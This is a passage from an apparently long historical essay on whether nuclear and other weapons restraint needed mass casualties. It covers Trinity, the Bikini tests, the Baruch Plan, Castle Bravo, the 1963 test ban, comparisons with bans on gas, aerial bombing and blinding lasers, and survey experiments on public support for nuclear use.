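The two policies were more compatible than they appear. By NSC-30's reasoning, the way to avoid using the bomb was to make Moscow believe that America would use it, and a large stockpile made that threat more credible. Horror at the deaths could strengthen this reasoning, because a president who dreaded another atomic attack had more reason to deter a war. The deaths may therefore have encouraged non-use without limiting arsenals, and perhaps even helped to enlarge them.

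The growth of the stockpile also removed one of the excuses for restraint. In 1950 a general could say that there weren't enough bombs, but that was no longer true by the middle of the decade, so scarcity didn't hold Eisenhower back over Taiwan in 1958.

### Reasons that needed victims

A demonstration could have given presidents some of their reasons for holding back. Other reasons were unrelated to the events of 1945, and a few depended on the deaths in Japan.

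| Reason for restraint | Where it mattered | Would it have existed after a demonstration? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few bombs, or no good targets | Korea | Yes, regardless of what happened in 1945 |
| Fear of Soviet retaliation | Mainly the later 1950s | Yes, once Moscow had enough bombs |
| Awareness of the weapon's power | Truman in 1948, Eisenhower by 1958 | Yes |
| Allied and foreign opinion | Korea, Vietnam | Partly |
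| Knowledge of radiation sickness | Public debate from 1946 | Later, through fallout from tests |
| A president's horror at having killed civilians | Truman, 1945 to 1953 | No |

It is unclear whether the deaths were needed for foreign opinion to restrain American officials, who could imagine the reaction to a destroyed city before there was one. On 29 May 1945 Marshall spoke of the "opprobrium" that might follow an ill-considered use of the bomb, and on 6 June Stimson told Truman that the bombing of civilians could harm America's reputation. The attack went ahead anyway. Fear of disgrace seems to have been a weak restraint in 1945, at least against an enemy in a long war. By 1950 Emmerson could point to feelings that Asian governments already had, which made a stronger argument than a forecast.

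Truman's horror is the one reason for restraint that no test could have supplied. He felt confident after reading about Trinity, and less than three weeks later, after learning about Hiroshima, he stopped the bombing. But it's difficult to find a decision that his horror alone determined. Japan was already suing for peace when he stopped the bombing, and in Korea he had half a dozen reasons to hold back. His memory of the victims probably mattered most in July 1948, when America still had a nuclear monopoly, Berlin was under blockade and his whole defence establishment wanted the bombs. Even then, the generals were asking for custody, not for permission to attack, and a president who had never killed anyone with the weapon might have granted their request while keeping the decision to use it for himself.

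## Witnessed tests and the attempt at international control, 1946 to 1963

In May 1948, Truman wished that "Stalin and his boys" could see an atomic test. Two Soviet observers had already seen two, in July 1946, from an American ship in the Pacific. Guests from ten other countries watched with them, while their governments were discussing a plan for international control of atomic energy. This is the closest anyone has come to trying the Franck committee's idea.

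The main weakness of all such comparisons is that every audience after August 1945 already knew what the bomb did to a city. Spectators at a later test may have been frightened because they knew about Hiroshima, or disappointed because they compared the test with it. Only the Trinity test in July 1945 had witnesses who didn't know about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and most of them had helped to build the bomb.

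### The witnesses at Trinity

A few hundred people watched the Trinity test before dawn on 16 July 1945. General Thomas Farrell, Groves's deputy, called its effects "unprecedented, magnificent, beautiful, stupendous and terrifying", and wrote that the roar that followed "warned of doomsday". Groves included these impressions in the report that cheered Truman at Potsdam. Oppenheimer recalled twenty years later that a few people had laughed, a few had cried and most had been silent. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, told Oppenheimer that they were now all sons of bitches. Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated the bomb's power from how far they blew.

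The witnesses' awe changed very little. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence were all there, and none of them is known to have asked the Interim Committee to reconsider the advice they had endorsed exactly a month earlier. Groves wrote in his memoirs that when Farrell told him the war was over, he replied that it would be over after they dropped two bombs on Japan.

The Trinity witnesses had worked for years towards a successful explosion, and their country was at war, so we can't infer from their reactions how a Soviet or French delegation would have responded. A foreign witness whose country had no bomb would have had more reason to be afraid. Still, Trinity is the only case in which people saw the weapon before it had killed anyone, and seeing it did not persuade those with a use for it to hold back.

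### The guests at Bikini

Operation Crossroads, the test series of July 1946, began as a dispute between the Army Air Forces, which wanted to sink captured Japanese warships with atomic bombs, and the Navy, which wanted to show that ships were not obsolete. The National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) reproduces many of the documents. A joint task force anchored more than ninety target ships in the lagoon of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands. The Navy had told the atoll's 167 inhabitants that the tests were "for the good of mankind" and, in March, moved them to another island, where food and water ran short. They were never able to return permanently. Wellerstein (2016) points out in *Operation Crossroads at 70* that America had only about ten atomic bombs at the time and used two of them at Bikini.

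For the Bikini tests, the American government invited two observers from each of the other countries on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission: Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, Egypt, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland and the Soviet Union. Members of Congress also came, along with 168 journalists by the count of the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). The Franck committee had wanted an explosion staged for foreign witnesses, but The National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* describes the foreign officials at Bikini as "somewhat of an afterthought".

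Moscow sent Simon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project, and the physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov. Wellerstein adds a third man, a naval captain who came as a correspondent for the periodical *Red Fleet*.

Some Americans doubted that this was a sensible way to treat a country they were negotiating with. Senator Scott Lucas worried about a "grandiose display of atomic power", and Truman put off the first test from 15 May to 1 July so that it would not clash with the talks at the United Nations. Oppenheimer objected to the choice of target, telling Truman that the effect on ships was a trivial problem because the weapon's overwhelming effectiveness lay in bombarding cities. Armoured warships were also among the hardest targets to destroy, which made them a poor choice for frightening the world. The Federation of American Scientists, a new lobby representing many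 of the Los Alamos scientists, warned that a single bomb might sink only one or two ships and that people would draw the wrong conclusion.

### What the observers saw

People expected the first test to have enormous effects. *Breath-Holding Before a Blast* (1946) described a man who feared the bomb would destroy gravity, and a taxi driver in Portland, Oregon, who was waiting for radioactive waves to "peel his skin like a banana".

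On 1 July a bomber dropped a copy of the Nagasaki bomb and missed the aiming point by 1,500 to 2,000 feet. Five ships sank and about forty were damaged. The reporters, 20 miles away, treated the test as more or less a dud. Colonel Lyle Seeman, one of Groves's aides, watched from about the same distance and told Groves that the heat, blast and sound were "only faintly perceptible". Alexandrov pointed at the cloud, shrugged and said "Not so much", according to *Time*. William Laurence of the *New York Times*, who had also seen the explosions at Trinity and Nagasaki, thought this one was weaker. Its cloud was 4,400 feet across after five minutes, compared with about 7,500 feet at Trinity.

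Meshcheryakov wrote a 110-page report for Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet atomic project, and Beria summarised it for Stalin. The historian David Holloway found the phrase "general disappointment with the results of the explosion" in a memorandum for Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, that drew on the observers' reports. Soviet leaders had therefore received a fairly full account of an atomic test two years before Truman made his wish, and the account of the first explosion was not frightening.

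People who could see the ships clearly were more impressed. Another of Groves's officers studied the fleet through field glasses and concluded that it had suffered "a staggering blow". The Joint Chiefs' Evaluation Board reported in a top secret message that radiation would have killed everybody on ships within a mile.

The second test, on 25 July, was an underwater explosion that threw up a column of water over a mile high. It sank nine ships, including a battleship and an aircraft carrier, and drenched most of the others with radioactive spray. Every pig on the target ships died within a month. The board wrote that the contaminated ships had become "radioactive stoves" which would have burned all living things aboard. Sailors scrubbed the decks with brushes, water and lye, but Geiger counters still detected radiation. The commanding admiral gave up most of the decontamination in August,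 after his radiation adviser had repeatedly urged him to stop.

Very little of this reached the public that summer. The Navy kept the contamination as quiet as it could. Delgado, in *The Archeology of the Atomic Bomb*, dates wider awareness to 1948, when David Bradley, a doctor on the radiation team, published his diary as *No Place to Hide*. The book spent ten weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list.

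The demonstration at Bikini therefore left out the most alarming result. A government that demonstrates a weapon decides how far away the guests stand, what it blows up and which measurements it publishes. The army and navy had military reasons for most of their choices, but those choices made the bomb seem less dangerous than it was. Franck's committee had said little about such details, which turned out to matter.

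### A sense of relief

When Laurence came home, he found that the world's awe of the bomb had "largely evaporated". He thought "a sense of relief unrelated to the grim reality of the situation" had replaced it. People had expected one bomb to sink the whole fleet, punch a hole in the ocean floor and raise tidal waves. When it did none of this, they were eager to conclude that it was just another weapon.

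This is one journalist's impression, and Delgado notes that Laurence failed to report how dangerous the radiation was. But others noticed something similar at the time. Frank Beswick, a British Labour MP on the observers' ship, said after the first test that the worst result would be for the public to become cynical or blasé about the bomb. A Canadian air vice-marshal deplored the tendency to minimise the bomb's effects, because he believed fear of it was pushing countries to cooperate more than they ever would otherwise. The French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt was bored and asked to leave after the first explosion, but his superiors made him stay for the sake of appearances. These accounts come from an American official's notes on the foreign guests, in the National Security Archive collection.

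American Heritage's *Big Bang at Bikini* (1996) also describes the relief, and blames official secrecy for encouraging it. A rear admiral praised the tests for their "psychological benefits to the public". But the New Zealand Listener's editorial *A Bomb Falls* (12 July 1946) complained that Bikini had added to people's fear without telling them how to escape the danger.

Even when a test produced fear, the fear could fade. The Saturday Evening Post's *How You Can Survive an A-Bomb Blast* (2012) reprints an article by a man who had seen the wreckage at Bikini and come away almost certain that atomic weapons would destroy a large part of humanity. After reading the full reports, he decided that the bomb "definitely does not mean the liquidation of mankind". Laurence went through the same change in a single morning in 1956, when he watched a hydrogen bomb explode in the Pacific. He first felt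 that he was having a nightmare with his eyes open, but as he kept watching he began to think of the cloud as "a protective umbrella" that would shield mankind from atomic war (Undark, 2017). Laurence had written press material for the Manhattan Project and was never a detached witness, but his second thought was the idea of deterrence, which many officials reached independently.

The members of the Evaluation Board, who knew more about the tests than anyone, warned in their final report that atomic weapons, together with others such as germs, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". They finished the report more than a year after the tests, and an officer who read a draft said it had scared the hell out of him. But the board advised America to keep its lead in atomic warfare, and said Congress should define when a president could attack a country that was preparing to use atomic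 weapons, or perhaps merely making the material for them. Officials found this so embarrassing that the report stayed secret until 1975.

The board, chaired by Arthur Compton's brother Karl, was deeply frightened, and it asked for more bombs. This is a problem for both Franck's plan and Arthur Compton's case for an attack, which assumed that frightened governments would turn to international control.

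### The Baruch Plan

The United Nations was considering an American proposal for international control throughout the Bikini tests. The financier Bernard Baruch had presented it to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, seventeen days before the first test. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mine onwards, and would send inspectors into every country. States that broke the rules would be punished, and none of the great powers could use its Security Council veto to protect an offender. Once the system was working, America would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Much of this resembled the Franck committee's suggestions about rationing ore and posting agents at the mines.

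The problem was the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and submit its uranium to the authority while America still had bombs, and then trust America to give them up. On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with a treaty that would first ban the weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

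On board ship the two Soviet observers were blunter than their diplomats, saying the plan left America in too powerful a position. When somebody reminded them that America had promised to destroy its bombs, they answered, "But we don't believe you." Other observers also objected to an American monopoly lasting until the controls were in place, according to the National Security Archive.

The objection was reasonable. So was the American objection to Gromyko's version, since a ban without inspectors would have relied on Stalin's word. Each government asked the other to take the first irreversible step. It isn't clear that America would have kept its side of the bargain. American Heritage argues that Congress would very probably have refused to give up what it believed was an impenetrable secret, and that the Soviet rejection meant Congress never had to decide.

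### Stalin before and after Hiroshima

Stalin learned of the American project from spies long before he heard of it from Truman. By September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet work, was telling Beria about "very extensive" new material, in a letter quoted in *Notes on Dark Sun*. Yet the Soviet effort remained modest during the war with Germany. At Potsdam on 24 July 1945, eight days after Trinity, Truman mentioned to Stalin that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and Stalin showed little interest.

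On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the order for an all-out programme. The first Soviet test came four years and nine days later, on 29 August 1949 (Weapons and Warfare). Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin did not take the weapon seriously until Hiroshima showed what it could do. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* agrees that by then he "could not deny that nuclear weapons were a real threat". The Franck committee had expected the race to begin the morning after the bomb was revealed, and that rivals would need three or four years. It was about two weeks early on the start and roughly right on the duration.

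If Holloway is right, an explosion on an island might have impressed Stalin less than Hiroshima did, and he might have put less money into his own bomb, at least for a while. But he would also have had less reason to let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union in order to get rid of America's bomb. If the island explosion had impressed him as much as Hiroshima, he would presumably have given the same order to build one. The Chicago plan could have worked only if he was worried enough to negotiate but not enough to build a bomb, and nothing known about him suggests that he would have reacted that way.

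The invitation to Bikini may even have helped him a little. Meshcheryakov's experience there became a qualification for helping to plan the first Soviet test. Right after that test, Beria reportedly asked Meshcheryakov whether it had looked like the American one, so that Beria could tell Stalin it had succeeded. The Soviet Union held the test in secret in Kazakhstan and did not invite the Americans in return. Time reported that in August 1946 Alexandrov had told reporters in San Francisco that his country would hold its own test and very likely invite members of the United Nations, though he later denied saying so.

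### Whether an unused bomb would have earned trust

In the summer of 1946, America showed the bomb to representatives of other nations and offered to renounce it on conditions. The Franck committee had asked for both. But America could not tell them that it had possessed the bomb during the war and chosen not to use it.

The notes on the foreign observers give a rough idea of how much that might have mattered to the Soviet guests. Alexandrov and Meshcheryakov took offence at a cabin without portholes and threatened to leave over an article in the ship's newspaper about an anti-Soviet book. When the ship reached the fortified island of Truk, Alexandrov asked, "Is this humanity or is this imperialism?" He told an American biologist that the purpose of the tests was "to frighten the Soviets", that they were "not afraid", and that they had "wonderful planes" which could bomb American cities.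 The biologist suspected he was bluffing. In these recorded complaints, neither man cited the bombing of Japan as a reason for distrust.

The conduct of two men who knew that Moscow would hear about it is weak evidence, and an American with an interest in Soviet secrets wrote the notes. But the two men's resentment was directed at American power and how America might use it. If America had not used the bomb on a city, it would still have had its monopoly, its island bases and its wish to keep its weapons until the inspectors were at work, and Stalin would still have known that his allies had hidden the project from him for years.

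The committee's best defence is that it wanted the invitation to go out earlier. In the summer of 1945 the alliance still existed, and telling Moscow about the weapon before using it would have been a real concession. By July 1946 the wartime allies were already quarrelling, and the armed forces were running the tests. The Bikini tests therefore don't rule out that an earlier and more generous demonstration would have gone better. Franck and his colleagues were probably right that it would have improved America's standing with Britain, France and the smaller countries. But the Baruch Plan failed because Moscow and Washington could not agree on who should give up what first, and they would still have disagreed if the United States had never used the bomb on a city.

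### Castle Bravo and the tuna boat

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test code-named Castle Bravo, which nobody meant as a demonstration. The yield was 15 megatons, more than twice what the bomb's designers had expected and about 650 times that of either bomb tested there in 1946. Fallout drifted east over inhabited atolls and over a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was fishing roughly 80 miles away, outside the declared danger zone. The 23 men on board were ill by the time they reached port two weeks later. Aikichi Kuboyama, the radio operator, died in September.

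Thousands of pounds of the *Lucky Dragon*'s contaminated catch had gone to market before anyone understood what had happened. In the panic, police ordered a thousand tons of other fish destroyed because it had been mixed with the catch, and fish prices fell by half overnight. These figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, an early account that isn't reliable in every detail. It describes the boat as condemned to be burned and sunk, but the boat is now in a museum in Tokyo. Within about a year and a half, more than 30 million Japanese had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

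The underwater test of 1946 had produced the same kind of invisible contamination in the same lagoon, but the public had hardly noticed. Bravo was vastly larger, which must account for some of the difference. It also made people visibly ill where the American authorities could not control the news. Marshall Islanders suffered from the fallout too, but America administered their islands. The fishermen sailed home to a country with its own doctors, laboratories and newspapers. Japanese scientists could analyse the ash from the boat's deck, whereas people outside the government had previously depended largely on what officials chose to release about fallout.

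Japan was also the only country where radiation sickness was a living memory. The Future of Life Institute account attributes the extent of the panic to the experience of 1945 and the importance of fish in the Japanese diet. The scandal might have been smaller if the tuna boat had come from a country with no such memory.

### From fallout to the test ban

Outside Japan, people were mostly afraid for themselves and their children. By July 1953, before Bravo, scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. According to Tannenwald, the protests spread through North America, western Europe and Japan and peaked in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, warned in an April 1957 broadcast that more radioactivity from the bombs would be a catastrophe for the human race. From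 that year, some protesters trespassed on weapons sites or sailed into the testing zones. Western governments put peace groups under surveillance and withheld information about radiation.

The pressure partly worked. In August 1958, Eisenhower's advisers brought him enthusiastic reports of recent tests. He replied that the new weapons were tremendously powerful but not as powerful as world opinion. America, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing that year. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and America soon followed. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

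The 1963 test ban is the best example of tests leading to a formal limit on nuclear weapons. No other city had to be destroyed to bring it about, but people did have to be harmed. The explosions at Bikini in 1946, which injured nobody that the public knew of, had left people calmer and the Evaluation Board more warlike. The movement against testing grew after fishermen fell sick from fallout and strontium was found in milk. There were far fewer known victims than in 1945, and most of the protesters had never seen one. They feared contamination that laboratories could measure and that might already be in their own food. Evidence of that kind seems to have moved the public far more than the sight of an enormous explosion.

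The treaty also dealt only with fallout, the complaint behind it. It did not ban the use of atomic weapons, limit arsenals, or put any atomic plant under international control. America and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out hundreds more. With most of the fallout gone, the protests died down. Tannenwald argues that the ban helped non-use indirectly, because governments had never before agreed to stop testing a weapon, and the agreement confirmed that this one was special. That is plausible, though by 1963 the custom of non-use was already eighteen years old.

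## Other weapons limited with and without mass casualties

The test ban of 1963 came after fallout had visibly harmed fishermen and raised fears about children's milk. But governments have limited weapons that had killed people horribly, and left untried ones alone, less often than one might expect if restraint generally needed victims.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the present. They argue that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, and that military value usually counts for more. A limit must also be workable, with a clear line, a way to detect cheating and preferably few countries to persuade. On this account, casualties can make a weapon seem more horrible without reducing its military value.

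### Poison gas

In 1899, before gas had killed anyone on a modern battlefield, governments at the Hague Peace Conference agreed not to fire projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gases. The agreement failed in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which killed or injured 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only gas in projectiles, though it had already fired gas shells twice, without effect. Britain released its own chlorine within months. By the end of the war, the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells, and gas had killed about 90,000 people.

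The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, though many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. In the Second World War, Britain, America, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas and hardly used any of it in battle. Japan used small amounts against China, which had none. Germany murdered people in gas chambers but did not use gas against armies that could retaliate.

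Franck and colleagues cited the restraint on poison gas in June 1945, while it was still holding. America had large stocks of gas, but polls showed that the public would disapprove of using it on Japan even to shorten the war. They thought this revulsion partly irrational, since they considered gas no more inhuman than bombs and bullets. Still, they inferred that Americans who understood the atomic bomb might not support dropping it on a city either. They also used the example of gas to answer the objection that Congress would want a return on the money spent on the bomb, since the public evidently accepted keeping a weapon for an extreme emergency.

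The gas precedent shows that a country can fight a total war without using a weapon it owns. But Americans in 1945 knew what gas did because it had already killed many soldiers. Compton could have used the same example to argue that people must see a weapon used before they will renounce it. He could have added that an earlier ban, agreed before those deaths, had collapsed.

The deaths may not have been decisive, though. Scharre and Lamberth think the two world wars differed mainly because by 1939 governments knew gas would not win battles and expected the enemy to retaliate with it. Britain still planned to use gas on German-held ports if Germany invaded, and America considered it for the invasion of Japan. Later users mostly chose victims who could not retaliate. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Bashar al-Assad's government used it on Syrian civilians. The Iran-Iraq War was an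 exception, since both sides used gas extensively, according to Scharre and Lamberth.

If this is right, governments held back partly because the First World War had shown that gas was disappointing. A peacetime demonstration in, say, 1913 might have convinced foreign officers that gas worked, and they could well have ordered it for their own armies. Chlorine was very effective at Ypres against men without masks, and its limits became clear only as armies found ways to protect themselves.

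### Bombing from the air

The delegates of 1899 also banned launching explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". They had very little evidence of what such attacks could do. When Austria besieged Venice in 1849, it sent up paper balloons carrying explosives, and some drifted back and blew up over the Austrians. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), Captain Crozier, an American delegate, thought balloons so inaccurate that their bombs might hit people unconnected with the fighting and bring the attacker no practical advantage. He expected the technology to improve, so he proposed limiting the ban to five years.

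The prohibition ended on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. By the next Hague conference, in 1907, inventors had built steerable airships and aeroplanes. Twenty-seven of the 44 states present adopted a new version, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan refused. It applied only if every country in a war had joined, so it had almost no chance of restraining anyone. About a month after the First World War began, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany had never accepted the renewed ban on bombing from balloons, although Scharre and Lamberth describe the attack as happening despite the Hague prohibitions.

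Governments had renounced bombing from the air while they thought it useless, and those with promising aircraft abandoned that commitment as soon as they changed their minds. They had no formal way of checking compliance but hardly needed one, because people on the ground could see an airship overhead.

Casualties also failed to bring restraint in aerial bombing. German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War and terrified many more. Lawyers drafted rules of air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians, and in September 1939 President Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments to refrain from it. Over the next six years, bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians and became a normal part of war. Scharre and Lamberth note that governments had understood the danger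 to cities in advance, whereas they fully grasped the horror of gas and nuclear weapons only after using them. Neither foresight nor experience was enough to prevent the bombing, because air forces believed it would win wars. The draft rules were also hard to follow. They allowed some bombing near the front line and forbade it elsewhere, although factories and railway stations stood among houses.

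### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments agreed to the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. These weapons had hurt almost nobody. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that Sweden first proposed such a ban in 1973. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction.

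In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), who was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the four meetings of experts it held between 1989 and 1991. Laser specialists and ophthalmologists worked out what the beams would do to an eye, and doctors and psychiatrists compared sudden blindness with other war injuries. They needed the comparison because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The Red Cross sent the findings to every state.

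The volume was too long for campaigning, so in September 1994 the Red Cross published an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. So even the best-known ban on a weapon without victims drew on the suffering of real people, though a different weapon had injured them more than seventy years earlier.

The expert evidence persuaded many governments, but the American government still opposed a protocol in January 1995. That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a portable laser that could be used to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Human Rights Watch reported that the American army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that the army said could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because officials who had expected such weapons only in the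 distant future could now read a sales leaflet for one. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry. He reversed American policy on 1 September, and in October the Pentagon cancelled the laser rifle programme, which had been expected to cost $250 million.

Armies gave up very little when permanently blinding lasers were banned, and they knew exactly what they were giving up. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, notes that armies could still use lasers to aim and to temporarily dazzle people. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but others objected that this would require inspections, and the protocol has no verification system.

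It is slightly uncertain whether blinding lasers had any victims before they were banned. Ratnasabapathy's *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (1995) reports that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier in 1991, and that the Red Cross considered him one of the first known victims. Yet in a 1998 statement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the Red Cross said blinding lasers were the first weapon since exploding bullets in 1868 to be outlawed before reaching the battlefield. This overlooks the 1899 declaration against gas, which also came before the weapon's use but failed to prevent it.

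The laser ban has lasted better. Crootof wrote in November 2015 that no party had ever violated it. About two weeks later, the Chinese military's newspaper reported that China had been updating its blinding lasers, which the Washington Free Beacon described as an apparent violation. But the protocol bans using and transferring such lasers, not owning them, so China's possession of them would be a bad sign but not necessarily a breach.

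The same conference was mainly about landmines. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million of them in 68 countries, and they had killed thousands of civilians. Yet the delegates failed to agree on new limits for mines and banned blinding lasers instead (United Nations, *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention*, 1995). Armies used mines but had little need for blinding lasers. The mine casualties did matter later, when campaigners angry about the failure helped persuade 122 states to sign a separate ban in 1997.

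### Orbit, germs and the weather

During the Cold War, governments made three agreements about weapons that had few known victims or none.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. Nobody had been attacked from orbit, but the negotiators knew a great deal about nuclear explosions, including what two of them had done to Japanese cities, so the treaty is an imperfect example of restraint without mass casualties. The American and Soviet governments also gave up little, because their missiles on the ground could already reach each other's territory. Only those two countries had to be persuaded, and the treaty provides for observing launches and visiting installations on the moon. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) count it as a success.

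The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the Geneva Protocol by prohibiting states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. Its negotiators didn't need a military demonstration to know what plague or smallpox could do. Japan had also killed people by spreading disease in China during the Second World War, though few outsiders knew much about it. Germs were awkward for an army to use, since they act slowly and may infect its own side. A state that had nuclear weapons could give up germ weapons without losing its main deterrent.

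The convention was weak on compliance because it has no inspectors, and a government that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even as it signed, the Soviet Union was building a second generation of biological weapons in a huge secret programme that continued into the 1990s. Scharre and Lamberth still rank the convention among the most successful bans. That ranking is generous if the ban is judged as a limit on arsenals, since one of the two superpowers ignored it for two decades. The ban looks better as a restraint on use, because the Soviet violation that Scharre and Lamberth describe was a secret programme, not an attack.

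The environmental modification treaty of 1977 bans hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". American officials worried in the early 1970s about what future technology might allow, and in 1972 the United States renounced such methods on its own. The negotiators relied mostly on forecasts. Scharre and Lamberth say that environmental weapons would undoubtedly have military value, but nobody had a reliable one to give up. Complaints again go to the Security Council. As far as anyone knows, the limit has held, but it is hard to credit the treaty for much of that when armies may have been unable to build the weapons.

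### Victims and usefulness

| Limit | Earlier victims of the weapon | Military value at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | None in modern war | Unknown | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Explosives from balloons, 1899 | Very few | Thought low, soon high | Expired in 1905 |
| Use of gas, 1925 | About 90,000 dead | Modest | Mostly held in battle in the Second World War, with later breaches |
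| Bombing of civilians, 1923 and 1938 | About 1,400 dead in Britain alone | Thought very high | Failed |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | None from orbit | Low | Held |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Some, little known | Low or uncertain | Secret Soviet violation |
| Environmental weapons, 1977 | None established | Unproven | Held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | At most a few | Low | Mostly held |

Restraint sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, whether or not the weapon had caused mass casualties. The successes match low military value much more closely. This record is enough to reject the claim that governments never limit a weapon until it has killed many people, since one counterexample would disprove it and the laser protocol comes very close to being one.

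Eight cases are too few to estimate how often restraint without victims works, and they aren't independent, because the later bans on gas and germs built on much older prohibitions of poison. Judgements of military value are also partly hindsight, since people may call a weapon useless because armies gave it up. Gas had some value, if only because it forced soldiers to fight in masks. Scharre and Lamberth's review covers formal agreements better than quiet decisions not to build a weapon, which leave less of a record.

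Governments have sometimes limited weapons they valued highly without first being horrified by their use. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, America, Japan, France and Italy limited their large warships because they feared an expensive arms race. The limits lasted about 14 years, until Japan refused to renew them. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences for the sake of stability, and it lasted until 2002. In both cases, a few governments agreed to limit how much they built, and their rivals could see whether they complied. These cases suggest that governments can limit arsenals without mass casualties, but the treaties did not require anyone to abandon the weapon or refrain from using it in war.

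The atomic bomb was unlikely to be restrained in 1945 without first claiming victims. Only the United States had it, the enemy couldn't retaliate in kind, and American leaders thought it might end the war. None of the bans that held without many earlier victims applied to such a weapon. Two bans adopted in 1899 covered weapons that armies had hardly used but later found promising. The ban on balloon attacks expired nine years before the First World War, and the ban on gas shells was still in force when the war began but collapsed within a year.

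## Survey experiments on victims, vivid evidence and support for restraint

Researchers can't directly test how the 1940s would have gone without the bombing of Hiroshima, but they can tell one randomly chosen group of people about a weapon's victims, tell another group nothing, and compare their answers. Political scientists have run many such experiments on nuclear weapons over the past decade or so, and a few researchers have begun to run them on AI. The experiments measure what people say they would approve of, which is very different from what governments do. But they can separate influences that reached the public of the 1940s and 1950s more or less together, such as the number of dead, the nature of the injuries and the usefulness of the bomb.

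### Whether Americans would refuse a useful bomb

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013), a survey experiment on Americans, found only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. People became far more willing to use them when they had an advantage over conventional weapons in destroying an important target. If Hiroshima had left Americans with a moral prohibition, they would presumably have rejected a nuclear strike even when it promised to work better than anything else. Those who objected seemed mainly to fear a precedent that might lead another state to use such a weapon against America or its allies. That concern is prudential, and fits a tradition of non-use much better than a taboo.

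Polls had shown American approval of the 1945 bombings falling for decades, but pollsters had never asked people to choose between killing Japanese civilians and losing many American soldiers in an invasion (Stanford News, 2017). Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated that choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In July 2015 they gave a representative American sample a made-up news story in which Iran attacked an American warship, Congress declared war, and the president could either send troops to march on Tehran or drop an atomic bomb on an Iranian city. About 20,000 Americans would die in the march. Sixty per cent supported using the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and Sagan told a Harvard audience that almost 60 per cent still approved when it would kill two million.

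These respondents had grown up in a country where Hiroshima was well known, and most of them accepted a nuclear attack that was as bad or far worse. The deaths of 1945 were evidently not enough to make most Americans rule out a nuclear attack on a city, at least in a survey. The deaths may still have had an effect. Without them, approval might have been 60 per cent or 90 per cent, but Sagan and Valentino couldn't tell because they had no comparison group of Americans who had never heard of Hiroshima.

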